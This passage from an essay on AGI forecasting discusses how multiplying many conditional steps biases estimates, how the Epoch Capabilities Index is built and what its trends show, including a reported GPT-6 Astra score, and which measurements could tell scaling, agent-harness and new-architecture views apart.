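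The best-known AGI forecast of this kind is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). It defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and lists the steps needed to reach it. Each step has a probability between 16% and 95%, given that the earlier ones succeed, and the product is 0.4%. Using conditional probabilities avoids the crudest error, which is to treat the steps as independent. But raising the least likely step from 16% to 95% would raise the total only to about 2.4%. The low total comes more from the number of steps than from any one estimate, which is the pattern Yudkowsky warned about.

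A forecast of the combined route is open to the same criticism when it treats scale, agents and architecture as three requirements that must all be met. The 30% weight on "none missing" is a partial safeguard, because it allows for AGI arriving without meeting all three. Critics of long lists seldom mention the opposite error, which is to inflate the probability of AGI by listing many possible routes to it. If ten routes each have a 20% chance and are treated as independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%, and adding more routes raises it further.

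### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Disagreement over the weights will continue until some measurement favours one view. Sarma and colleagues argue that AGI forecasting has no resolved forecasts to calibrate against, and that extending a trend cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Forecasts of intermediate measurements can at least be checked within a year or two.

The most general of them is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For each benchmark, the method behind it assumes that

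expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* how sharply scores rise as capability grows. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Software fits all three to the known scores, which makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150. When it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

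Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. If 5 points still equal a doubling of task length, task length is growing sevenfold a year instead of 2.3-fold. By the end of February 2025, the reasoning trend was about 8 points above the other, more than a year of progress at the slower rate. Reasoning models therefore raised both the level of the scores and their rate of growth, whereas the arrival model treats a breakthrough as something that has either happened or not.

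Epoch AI fitted its trend to models released up to June 2026. The trend predicted a score of about 165 for 3 September, the day GPT-6 Astra came out, with a 90% interval of 162 to 171. Astra scored 166. It was OpenAI's largest training run and prompted the company's president to say that AGI had arrived, but its score was close to what the trend predicted. That counts equally against a sudden jump and a stall in progress.

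A single number, however, hides differences between a model's abilities. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Like METR's time horizon, the index can also keep rising while one ability is still missing.

A forecaster using the index could also easily double-count gains from agent software. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, note that their outside sources generally did not test every model with the same harness, so better harnesses may account for some of the 14 points a year. If they account for 4, extending the trend and then adding 4 points a year for agent software would make the forecast 20 points too high after five years, which is the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

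### Indicators that would separate the views

Four measurements would help more than the index alone, because the competing views expect different results from them.

| Indicator | If scale is enough | If agent software is the main gap | If a new method is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model in different harnesses | Gaps shrink with each new model | Gaps stay wide or grow | Gaps shrink, but some tasks defeat every harness |
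| Capability at fixed compute | Rises slowly | Rises as harnesses improve | Jumps when the method arrives |
| Tasks that need lasting learning | Larger models improve steadily | Better notes and search are enough | Progress stalls until weights can change |
| New methods tested at several scales | Gains stay modest at every scale | Gains stay modest at every scale | One method's gain grows with compute |

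Harness comparisons have the most measurements, with results ranging from no measurable gap to a gap of 80 points. The direction in which the gap changes matters more than any one comparison, so testers would need to run every new model in the same two harnesses, one minimal and one strong.

A comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 suggests that capability at fixed compute has risen. GPT-5 used less training compute, according to Epoch AI, because OpenAI concentrated on later training of a smaller model. It still scored 150 on the index, about 12 points more than GPT-4.5, which scaling pretraining can't explain. But GPT-5 also reasons at length before it answers, so part of the gain came from compute that the training figure leaves out. A fair test would have to fix both training compute and the compute used to answer. Falling prices are a poor substitute for such a test because they partly reflect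 competition between sellers. The price of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped about 13-fold a year on average, by an estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite.

Forecasters could look for new methods that resemble the transformer, whose advantage was modest in small experiments and grew with compute. To test for this pattern, a developer could train old and new designs at three or more compute budgets and publish the gain at each. A recent candidate is Inkling 2 Mini, a looped transformer that the company Thinking Machines released in November 2026. It scored 20 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models, and no model that uses as few parameters at a time scores higher. Comparing models by parameter count favours looped designs, which reuse their parameters, so this small-scale lead is weak evidence of how the design would perform with a hundred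 times more compute.

Training budgets will grow, and Sarma and colleagues expect the most informative evidence to come from runs that cost $10 billion or more. They would look beyond the usual benchmarks to performance on unfamiliar problems, causal reasoning and long tasks with many steps. They think steady gains there would strengthen the case for scaling, while brittle results despite the extra compute would suggest that the architecture is the problem.

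Lasting learning is the hardest of the four to measure and probably the most important, because supporters of a new method name it most often. A test could give an agent a hundred real jobs from one organisation over six months and record how quickly its error rate fell. It would need three versions of the agent: one that started fresh each time, one that kept notes, and one whose weights changed with experience. Each would be compared with a new hire doing the same jobs.

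The closest existing evidence is the trial on Epoch AI's own work that Hong reported, but it did not test whether the models would have improved with another six months of practice.
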